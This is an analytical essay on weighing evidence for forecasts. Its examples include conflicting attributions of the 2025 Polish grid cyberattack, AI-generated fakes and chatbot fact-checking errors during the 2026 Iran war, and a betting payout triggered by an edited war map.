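- Sandworm often attacks energy companies and has spied on Polish ones.
- No other group known to be active recently had used wipers against targets in the EU.

The first two points are weaker than they sound. Anyone who wants to destroy many files quickly without crashing the computer partway through has good reason to skip system folders and overwrite only parts of large files. The details also differ, since ZOV writes 4,098 bytes at a time, beginning with a Russian military symbol, while DynoWiper writes 16 random bytes. The fourth point relies entirely on past cases, so it would give the wrong answer the first time another group used a wiper.

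ESET itself gave a reason to doubt that Sandworm was responsible. The group had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or, in October 2022, by disguising a destructive attack as ransomware.

Dragos, an American company that specialises in industrial systems, reached a similar view with moderate confidence. Its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, and cites the company's work responding to the incident and Electrum's long record of attacks on power grids. However, it also describes the attack as a new approach, because it hit many small sites, while Electrum had previously targeted control centres and a large substation.

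### How CERT Polska reached Static Tundra

CERT Polska started from the machines the attackers had worked through, which included hacked Cisco routers and rented servers. It used commercial records of internet traffic to find other hacked devices with almost identical characteristics. It then reconstructed how the devices communicated, consulted security companies, and concluded that the pattern largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra.

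The attackers had used the overlapping machines to break in, transfer the stolen data, deploy the wiper and damage disks on a server. Static Tundra's known interest in energy companies and industrial devices also fitted the attack, but nobody had publicly tied the group to a destructive attack before.

The team also examined the evidence for Sandworm and found it too general to determine whether the group had taken part. DynoWiper resembled Sandworm's older wipers in behaviour and overall design, and the script that spread it used a familiar technique but shared no code with Sandworm's earlier scripts. The wiper used against the manufacturer had no distinctive features.

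Infrastructure evidence can also mislead. Two intruders can use the same hacked router, and the published descriptions of Static Tundra's network could help an imitator. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it. ESET says one address used in the attack belongs to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, which the attackers had probably hacked. Still, copying the traffic pattern of a whole network of devices takes more effort than writing a wiper that resembles someone else's.

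| Date in 2026 | Who | Whom they named | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Donald Tusk | Possibly Russia's intelligence services | None published |
| 23 January | ESET | Sandworm, medium confidence | Malware and methods |
| Late January | Dragos | Electrum, moderate confidence | Incident response, past attacks on grids |
| 30 January | CERT Polska | Static Tundra | Servers and routers |
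| 13 July | Britain and the EU | FSB Center 16 | None published with the statements |

### Whether both could be right

Both findings can be true if one Russian group broke in and another destroyed the data. ESET attributed only the wiper and said that a different group might have prepared the attack. It had already seen such an arrangement in Ukraine. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that an espionage group called UAC-0099 entered a company's network in July 2025. Researchers believe the group passed its access to Sandworm, which wiped data there in September. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes access sharing between state-backed groups as a growing practice that complicates attribution.

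A simple handover from one group to another does not quite fit the Polish evidence, because machines resembling Static Tundra's were still in use during the destruction. The first group would have had to lend its network as well as the stolen passwords, or carry out the destruction itself with a borrowed wiper.

Britain and the EU's member states then attributed the attack to Center 16 on 13 July. In its statement, published in the EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU said the unit sabotaged Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) supports this attribution. These governments may have secret intelligence, but they may also have relied on CERT Polska's analysis, in which case their statements add little evidence.

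The companies have not followed suit. In its review of the six months to March 2026, ESET still attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, still listed both attributions after an update on 31 July. Dragos contributed to that entry, so it isn't a neutral source on whether the question is still open.

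Suppose a forecaster's rough estimates before any technical evidence were 80% that Sandworm acted alone, 14% that Static Tundra did and 6% that they worked together. Malware like DynoWiper would have a 60% chance of appearing if Sandworm took part and a 30% chance if it did not. The overlap with Static Tundra's devices would have a 3% chance of appearing if Sandworm acted alone, 60% if Static Tundra did and 50% if they worked together. The chance that governments would name only Center 16 would be 10% if Sandworm acted alone and 50% otherwise.

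| After | Sandworm alone | Static Tundra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| The malware (23 January) | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| The servers and routers (30 January) | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| The government statements (13 July) | 6% | 55% | 39% |

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends most on the 0.03. If Sandworm working alone had a 10% chance of using such devices instead of 3%, it would still have been the favourite on 30 January, at 53%. But the malware moved the estimate very little, because Sandworm was already the obvious suspect and the resemblance was loose. ESET's announcement therefore mostly restated the prior.

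### Which forecasts depended on the agency

By the end of January, a fair estimate of the probability that Russia was responsible was about 97%. The attackers had asked for no ransom, their work had taken months, and investigators agreed that the group was Russian even though they disagreed about which group it was. The Record notes that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied such operations, but it would deny them whether or not Russia was responsible, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

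The chance that European governments would formally blame Russia depended on whether Russia was responsible and on their willingness to say so. Governments are often slow to do this. For example, the EU formally attributed the 2019–2020 hack of Austria's foreign ministry only in July 2026, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. Assuming a 40% chance that governments would blame Russia for the Polish attack by the end of July if Russia had done it, the forecast was about 39%. The forecast would have been almost the same for someone convinced that the GRU was responsible.

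The agency did matter for a question about whether those governments would name the FSB. Suppose a formal statement had a 60% chance of naming the FSB, a 10% chance of naming the GRU and a 30% chance of naming only Russia. The forecasts would then be about 23% for the FSB and 4% for the GRU. Someone who had stopped reading on 23 January would have given the GRU the higher probability.

Britain and the EU announced sanctions on the day they blamed the FSB, but the intelligence officers they described in the announcements were from the GRU, because the sanctions also covered many other operations. "Will the EU sanction Russian intelligence officers in July?" and "Will the EU sanction the officers responsible for the Polish attack?" were therefore different questions.

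Which Russian agency was responsible matters most for predicting the next attack. If it was the GRU, Sandworm had extended to a NATO country the destructive attacks it was already carrying out in Ukraine, where ESET investigated most of the group's more than ten destructive incidents of 2025. If it was the FSB, Static Tundra, a group known for long-term spying, had turned to sabotage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, called that possibility an escalation, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland believes Russian intelligence hackers were behind cyberattacks on country's energy facilities* (2026). Every energy company Static Tundra had gained access to would face a higher risk of a destructive attack than the group's history suggested.

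The motive doesn't help to choose between the two agencies. ESET suggests that the attackers may have wanted to strain Ukraine's winter electricity supply, which Poland helps to stabilise, but both agencies serve a government with that aim.

### An attack designed to mislead: Olympic Destroyer

The investigators' errors so far, if they are errors, came from similarities that nobody had faked. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and the Games' website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, analysts had found similarities between the malware and the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

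The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a hidden record, called the Rich header, of the tools that made them. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. In March 2018 researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the code had features that only a much later version could have produced. Someone had copied the header in to mislead investigators, which makes the attack a false flag.

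The possibility of forgery limits how strong such a clue can be as evidence. Suppose Lazarus malware would carry that exact header half the time, and another group's would carry it by accident once in a million. Without forgery, the likelihood ratio would be 500,000. If 5% of skilled attackers who wanted to hide would copy the header deliberately, the ratio would be about 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Further exact matches of the same type would hardly raise it, since a forger can copy several things as easily as one.

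In October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of Sandworm attacks that included this one. ESET lists it among Sandworm's operations.

Sandworm's history of deception is a reason to check whether someone planted clues in Poland, but nothing there resembles the copied header. DynoWiper resembles other wipers only vaguely, and a forger would want a more striking resemblance. The infrastructure evidence would be harder to fake, and a GRU group trying to escape blame would gain little by pointing to another part of the Russian state.

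### Faults mistaken for attacks, and an attack mistaken for a fault

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Speculation about a cyberattack began almost immediately, and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. Spain's grid operator said the next day that it had found no sign of an intrusion into its systems. In June, the Spanish government attributed the blackout to a voltage surge that the grid had failed to control, and said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

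The correct early forecast was low because large blackouts usually come from technical faults or weather, while the confirmed cases of hackers cutting power are few and mostly in Ukraine. A starting estimate of 2% was generous. Speculation should not have raised it, because people would speculate about hackers after any blackout of that size. The operator's statement was stronger evidence, though it covered only the operator's own systems and was made after only one day. It justified lowering the estimate below 1%, and the June report justified lowering it close to zero.

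In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected a common cause. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. These statements were good reason to put the probability of an attack at a few per cent. They were not yet as strong as the Spanish evidence, because they came after only days and did not explain the outages, while the Spanish explanation came after weeks.

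The operator of the second Polish plant made the opposite mistake. Contractors were doing maintenance when the turbine stopped, so the operator assumed they had made an error and told CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and investigated the stoppage as a possible attack. Proving that it was one took more than three months, partly because the attackers had wrecked the controller they came through and staff had reset the plant's other controllers to restart them, which erased the logs.

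Context accounts for the difference in judgement. Suppose a plant like this stops for ordinary reasons on one day in 100, and hackers stop it on one day in 100,000. On a normal day, an unexplained stoppage has about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. If hackers were attacking one such plant in 50 on 29 December, the chance that a stoppage that morning was an attack was 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 67%. Maintenance makes an innocent error more likely, but even if it raised the daily chance of an ordinary stoppage to 4%, the chance of an attack was still 33%, too high to dismiss.

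The operator had a sensible explanation and did not know what had happened elsewhere. An outside forecaster in the first week would have known even less. The reasoning worked here because investigators had already found intrusions at similar sites on the same morning. It does not justify suspecting every outage in a tense period. The November outages in the United States, for example, had in common only that they were close together.

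### How often attributions are wrong

No published dataset seems to give a reliable error rate for cyber attributions. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which a group of European research institutes maintains, records publicly reported attacks and who attributed them, to whom and when. Researchers can use these records to find how long attributions take and whether they come from a company, a victim or a government, but not how many are correct, because that requires knowing who carried out each attack.

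That knowledge is rare because states deny their operations and the people whom foreign prosecutors accuse usually stay at home, so the evidence rarely reaches trial. Investigators may never attribute incidents with no good clues, which leaves those incidents out of the count. Datasets that depend on public reports also miss attacks that a victim keeps secret or, as at the second Polish plant, mistakes for a fault.

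Counting revisions is a poor way to measure errors, because security companies have little reason to withdraw an attribution and nobody forces them to. A search for retractions would turn up no errors in the Polish case, even though the published attributions conflict. Companies also use different names for hacking groups, so when one says Sandworm and another says Electrum, someone coding the attributions has to decide whether that is agreement, disagreement or a single finding under two names.

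What can be counted in Poland is how the four published attributions (ESET, Dragos, CERT Polska, and Britain with the EU) would score under each explanation:

| What really happened | Wrong about the country | Wrong about the agency |
|---|---|---|
| FSB alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GRU alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Both agencies | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4, though all incomplete |

The error rate for naming the country is zero if Russia was responsible, as all four assume. The error rate for naming the agency is either 50% or zero, and treating the case as undecided would remove it from the count. A dataset that recorded only "Russia" would omit the disagreement over which agency was responsible.

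Most of the available official statistics don't bear directly on this question. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting systems in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. That figure could be a starting estimate of the chance that a serious incident at a British power company has a state link. It would be far too high for an ordinary website outage, because the centre deals with incidents that someone has already judged important. It also depends on the centre's judgments, which may be wrong.

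ESET named a group 25 days after the Polish attack, CERT Polska named a different one after 32 days, and Britain and the EU made their attributions after 196 days. A forecaster whose question closes within a month will usually have only a company's first judgement to go on. That judgement deserves considerable weight on which country was responsible when several kinds of evidence agree, but much less on which agency when it rests on similarities between programs.

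## Fabricated images and chatbot checks in the 2026 Iran war

Forging the clue in Olympic Destroyer took skilled programmers, but by 2026 anyone could make a convincing picture of a missile strike for little or no money. Many people did so after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The attack hit nuclear sites, military targets and Iran's leaders, and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at cities in the Gulf states. Israel extended its campaign to Lebanon, and the war continued into April.

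The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That count covers the fakes reporters found, but nobody counted the genuine images and videos from those weeks, so the share that was fake is unknown.

### A radar, a tower, a body and some painted jets

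The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite images on X of what it called an American radar in Qatar, destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) traced the "before" image to Google Earth, where it was dated February 2025 and showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" image was an AI-altered copy, with a row of cars parked in the same positions as a year earlier. On 3 March, three days after the war began, *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) reported that the altered image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. By late March the newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views.

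Iran had nonetheless hit both bases. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles struck the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images show damage to the base in Bahrain, including to a white dome visible in the faked pair. The fake could not show whether Iran had hit the radar. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, examined another picture of the supposed wreck, posted on 3 March, and found that it looked nothing like the real radar.

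A video of crowds watching a Bahraini high-rise burn was also AI-generated. Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared it, according to The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026). Two cars in it appear stuck together, and a man's elbow passes through a backpack. One copy, posted by a senior Indian lawyer, had nearly 80,000 views when The Quint's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iranian Strike in Bahrain* examined it. A suspected Iranian drone did strike a tower in Manama, Bahrain's capital, on 28 February, and genuine footage shows the strike at night. Indian television channels broadcast a genuine video of that strike but said it showed Dubai. Alt News (2026) identified the location as Manama from the words "Zaya Tower" on a neighbouring building.

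On 1 March an X account posted a picture of rescue workers around Khamenei's body and said Iran had released it. Iranian state media confirmed his death the same day, but no real image of the body has become public, according to Full Fact's *Fake image showing Ayatollah Ali Khamenei buried in rubble circulates online*. The Associated Press had exposed the picture as fake by the next day. Schenk (2026), in *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers*, uploaded it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which detected a watermark and also said that one hand had six fingers, though Schenk counted five. The watermark check reads a signal in the file, while the remark about the fingers was the chatbot's guess based on what fakes usually look like.

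The fourth picture seemed to show that American jets had bombed aircraft silhouettes painted on an Iranian runway. A Facebook page posted it on 6 March, and the post drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* (Islam, 2026). The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, it carried Google's watermark, and this time the picture was not based on a real event.

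The pictures should hardly have changed anyone's forecast. The estimates below are judgements about what the evidence supported.

| Claim | Before the picture | After it appeared | After its exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khamenei is dead | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Iran hit a tower in Bahrain | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Iran damaged the radar in Qatar | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| American jets bombed painted decoys | 1% | 2% | under 1% |

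A 25% probability that the radar was hit allows for missiles that reached the base but may have landed elsewhere on it. The Tehran Times would have announced a success with probability 0.9 if the radar had been hit and perhaps 0.6 if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The exposure of the fake image counts only slightly against the claim. A newspaper with a real picture would have used it, but Iran had no easy way to photograph a base in Qatar even after a successful strike.

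A watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited a picture, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the picture shows what it claims to show. SynthID marks only the output of Google's tools, and old footage passes because it is genuine. If a forecaster thinks a picture is 40% likely to be AI-made, and half of such fakes carry the watermark, a clean result lowers that probability only to 25%. Other detectors estimate from the look of the image. One rated the Khamenei picture 64.1% likely to be AI-generated, which would have been weak support for a verdict without the watermark.

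### Accounts that imitate investigators

Some fakes came from accounts that posed as open-source analysts. MizarVision, a real satellite-imagery company in Shanghai, publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. Somebody opened an X account in January with its stolen logo and posted a "satellite image" of burning oil facilities in Qatar, in which the smoke plumes were nearly identical copies of one another. The company had warned in February that any X account using its name was an impostor.

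Other accounts imitated news services. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two coordinated networks on X, with 23 and 18 identified accounts, whose posts drew about 1.1 billion views in the first month of the war. In the larger network, 80% of the accounts changed their usernames after the war began, often to names that sounded like foreign news outlets. One account in the smaller network had changed its name 69 times since 2021. Most of the accounts had bought the blue check mark that X once gave to accounts whose identity it had verified. ISD found no firm evidence that a state ran either network and could not tell whether the motive was money or ideology.

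Posts from these networks can easily be mistaken for corroboration. At least 82% of each network's reposts were of its own members' posts. Within 24 hours, seven accounts posted the same picture with similar captions about the supposed death of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Those seven posts deserved no more weight than one, like the repeated alarms at Ispra.

Nobody has published the share of these accounts' claims that were false. ISD measured the accounts' reach and coordination. The most viewed post in the larger network listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and that list is not obviously fabricated. Views are also a poor measure of belief, because a view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and automated accounts may inflate the number.

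X pays subscribers according to the engagement their posts attract, so a false video earns as much as a true one that attracts the same engagement. X's head of product said the company had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. All 31 were renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began. On 3 March X announced that anyone who posted AI-generated war videos without saying so would lose payments for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. The rule does not cover old footage or video-game clips.

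Enforcement depends partly on Community Notes, which X displays only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*, looked at notes on unlabelled AI images and videos of the war in its first days. They found 11 displayed notes, on posts with 36 million views, and at least 38 proposed notes that X had not displayed, on posts with 47 million views. X had shown about 22% of the notes in the sample, so the absence of a note was almost no evidence that a post was genuine.

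Brookings (2026) counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. They made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. These figures measure how often users suspected AI, and some of those users were wrong. The search terms also included "bot" and "palm" (the name of an old Google model), so the count may have picked up notes about the Palm Jumeirah, a Dubai island that Iran had attacked.

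Fakes also got past professional editors. Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very probably AI-generated, and other German outlets were affected. The pictures had come through the agency SalamPix and then a French agency. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them.

Official accounts were no more reliable. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Netanyahu's account posted a video in which he used an AI-generated voice to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Both posts had some basis in truth, since Netanyahu presumably approved the words and missiles had hit a school.

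### The missing satellite images

Satellite pictures are the usual way to check claims about damage to a military base, but in this war they arrived late or not at all. Planet Labs, an American company with the largest fleet of Earth-observing satellites, delayed its high-resolution images of the region by four days, then by two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said at the time that they were not following government orders. According to Shakil (2026), Planet Labs told customers on 4 April that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict zone indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so.

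The companies said they wanted to keep adversaries from using the pictures for targeting. Critics pointed out that the restrictions also hid damage to American bases. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the Guardian, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that the restrictions had significantly delayed verification.

In peacetime, a destroyed radar would probably appear in commercial images within days, so a week without such an image would count against a claim that the radar had been destroyed. With a two-week delay, a week without an image is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). The restrictions should also have made people more suspicious of any recent, sharp picture of an American base, although other providers, such as Europe's Airbus, had supplied genuine ones.

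Forecasters needed to allow for more uncertainty on questions that would close before the images arrived. If someone estimated on 10 March that a radar was 29% likely to have been damaged, public information over the next few days was unlikely to change that estimate much.

### Genuine pictures dismissed as fakes

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 160 people, most of them children. Later analyses by Reuters, Bellingcat and others suggested that American forces had fired them. Opposition media and Iranians abroad dismissed genuine pictures of the victims as AI-generated or recycled. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that those dismissing the pictures had relied on aesthetic impressions, such as lighting that looked too good. Such doubts help anyone who wants to deny real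 evidence, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

Tuquero (2026) reports in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* that an authentic New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran drew similar accusations. A forecaster who distrusts every picture because many are fake will regularly reject authentic ones. Tuquero suggests a better test for large events, which is to check whether footage exists from only one angle when many people must have seen the event. A video purporting to show the American carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking failed this test, because thousands of sailors would have been there and nobody else had reported the loss. The lines on the ship's deck also did not match photographs of the carrier.

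### Chatbots asked to verify footage

As in the India–Pakistan fighting, many users asked X's chatbot, Grok, about content they doubted. Mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February. On 5 March, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use it for fact-checking.

The most careful measurement of how Grok handles war footage comes from the shorter Israel-Iran war of June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the conflict, nearly half of which dealt with misinformation and verification. It also examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, said to be in Tel Aviv, which had 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies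 confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but named a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

The 31% error rate comes from a single video, so it is a poor guide to how Grok would do on the next one, however many replies the video drew. It does show that a single answer was weak evidence. Suppose Grok confirms a fake 31% of the time and a genuine video 60% of the time. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which raises a 50% belief that the video is genuine to 66%. If Grok declines to confirm, the belief falls to about 37%.

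Grok's answers improved after the note appeared, and Grok cited it 67 times. But those replies repeated the note, so they did not independently corroborate it. In more than 170 replies that the researchers examined, Grok consistently said that it could not verify a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent.

In 2026 Grok often rejected real footage. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reports that it said videos of the Minab school were from Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014, and that footage of the victims' graves was from Jakarta. It identified a genuine video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in California, and did not change its answer when X's head of product told it to reconsider. Asked about an AI-generated video of falling missiles, it said in English that the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel, and in Arabic that it came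 from Gaza. Critics selected these examples, so they show that such errors happened but not how often. Still, they suggest that the 60% above may be generous.

Other chatbots made the same kind of mistake less publicly. In June 2025, NPR (2025) showed several of them an image that was not from the war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that it was not, but then attributed it to other military operations. Claude answered that it could not authenticate the image.

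Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer trial in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before publishing their fact-check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, several of them about the war. For example, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

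Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so its list of 39 entries cannot be used to calculate an error rate. One entry can also cover several chatbots' mistakes about the same claim. Thirty-three entries record errors from before Full Fact published, and they contain 60 wrong answers when each model is counted separately. Grok appears in 23 of the 33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini in the trial, appears in seven. The other six entries record errors made after Full Fact had published, and in five of them a chatbot repeated an earlier mistake.

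Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Corrections were online by then, so the retest shows little about the first hour. OpenAI objected more fairly that the questions contained links to posts rather than the image files.

### What newer chatbots do better

Chatbots do much better with written claims. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which Stanford researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published that day. The best three answered more than 93% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most errors came from failing to find the right article or relying on a different one. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always read it correctly.

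Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added one false detail. Grok 4 then scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Crisis questions often contain a false detail because the person asking has just read a rumour. Someone who asks "Why did Iran's drone destroy the radar in Qatar?" assumes that it did, and if that is false, the chatbot is less likely to answer correctly.

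A test from July 2026 was more encouraging on this point. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

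Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that called everything propaganda would have had a perfect score. The test does not measure how often the chatbots would reject a true report, which was Grok's typical error over Minab. NewsGuard had also finished its fact-checks before the test, and some of the stories were seven months old. The three-quarters figure is therefore an estimate of how well chatbots find and repeat existing corrections in English.

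A chatbot can still help by finding a correction in a language the forecaster does not read, or by identifying that a figure comes only from state media, as ChatGPT did with a petition against Taiwan's president. Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so today's chatbots probably make fewer errors, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the latest ones on fresh war footage that mixes real and fake. Until someone does, it is safer to ask a chatbot who first published a picture, or what text is visible in it, than whether it is real.

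### How often fact-checkers correct themselves

Most of the verdicts above come from fact-checkers, and chatbots and Community Notes also rely on them. Of the 49 notes in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample, 21 cited a fact-checking site. A fact-checker's error would therefore spread to sources that look independent.

Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, studied the corrections published by all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose code obliges them to correct every known mistake other than typing errors. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 organisations published 490 corrections, and 19 published none. At the typical organisation, corrections amounted to less than 1% of its fact-checks. The researchers then read a random sample of 299 corrections:

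| Type of correction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual update that left the conclusion unchanged | 171 | 57% |
| Typing or style | 64 | 21% |
| Change to the verdict or its method | 56 | 19% |
| Not in these groups | 8 | 3% |

If fewer than 1% of articles are corrected and a fifth of corrections are substantial, then a typical organisation changes the verdict or its basis in fewer than one article in 500. The true error rate could be higher, because the study counted only the errors that fact-checkers admitted. An organisation with no corrections may be unusually accurate or unusually reluctant to issue them. Organisations that published more fact-checks did not have noticeably higher or lower correction rates, so output does not explain the difference.

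About 37% of the sampled corrections came within 24 hours of the original article, and 26% came after a week or more. A verdict published this morning is therefore a little more likely to be corrected than one that has stood for a month, although most late changes are small.

A fact-checker's verdict would be far stronger evidence than a chatbot's even if fact-checkers' true error rate were 2%, ten times the floor. If fact-checkers call a fake picture fake 95% of the time and a genuine one fake 2% of the time, a verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 48. On the figures used earlier, Grok's refusal to confirm a picture has a ratio of about 1.7. However, a fact-checker's verdict usually takes a day or more to arrive.

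## Betting markets that settle on war reports

On Polymarket, one of the largest betting markets, users buy Yes or No shares in an event. Each winning share pays one dollar, so a Yes share that costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Because the market has to pay one side, its rules define the event in advance and often name a resolution source, the publication that decides the outcome. Someone then proposes a result, and if anyone disputes it, the holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on it.

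A trader is therefore forecasting what the source will publish by the deadline. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an army will take a crossroads by midnight, and a map decides the contract. The mapmakers wait for evidence, so they would show a real capture in time with probability 0.5. They would show a capture that had not happened with probability 0.01. The chance that the contract pays Yes is

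0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

The price would match the chance of a real capture, but only by coincidence. About half of the Yes payouts would be for captures that never happened.

### A Russian advance that existed only on a map

In November 2025, Russian forces were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, a page of trading data, gives the rules of a contract that depended on a single intersection. The contract would pay Yes if the map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, shaded any part of that intersection red by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 15 November. It would still pay if Russia later lost the intersection.

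404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that shading for the advance appeared on the map, the Polymarket contract paid out, and the shading then disappeared. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000%, which means they had paid about a third of a cent per share. Ukraine was still fighting for the town when that article appeared.

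On 17 November, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map on the night of 15 to 16 November, which staff had removed before the next day's work began. ISW stressed that the map does not show the battlefield in real time, and announced that a note would now mark it as unfinished while staff were editing it. The statement did not mention betting, but ISW separately told 404 Media that it objected strenuously to the use of its maps to settle bets.

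On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the employee had been fired. ISW did not comment. Nobody has publicly shown that this person made the edit for money. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media puts the advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington and many hours before the night ISW named.

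Sources also differ on how much was bet. Responsible Statecraft reports $1.3 million in bets on the town, while Struct lists $289,000 for the 15 November contract. The larger figure probably includes contracts with other deadlines.

A forecaster who started from the market's 0.3% and used the invented mapmaker probabilities above (a likelihood ratio of 50) would have put the chance of a real capture at about 13% after seeing the red shading. By then the contract was almost certain to pay out. Someone who had correctly dismissed the capture would have scored about 0.99 on the Brier scale, almost the worst possible result.

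The rules already excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", but the contract paid out anyway. Polymarket later used a stricter test. Orrery's *Will Russia enter Myrne by May 31, 2026?* describes a contract on another Ukrainian settlement that requires the shading to persist through ISW's next full daily update. That test would have blocked the Myrnohrad payout, since the edit was gone by morning, but it would not block a payout on a mistake that ISW's staff failed to notice for a day. The newer rules also accept shading for areas that Russian troops have only infiltrated, so a Yes does not necessarily mean that Russia controls the settlement.

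Losing bettors also suspect tampering in an ISW map of 29 October, which showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk shortly before another market settled. Two rival maps did not show the advance. This is weak evidence of tampering, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front and people who have lost money look hard for fraud.

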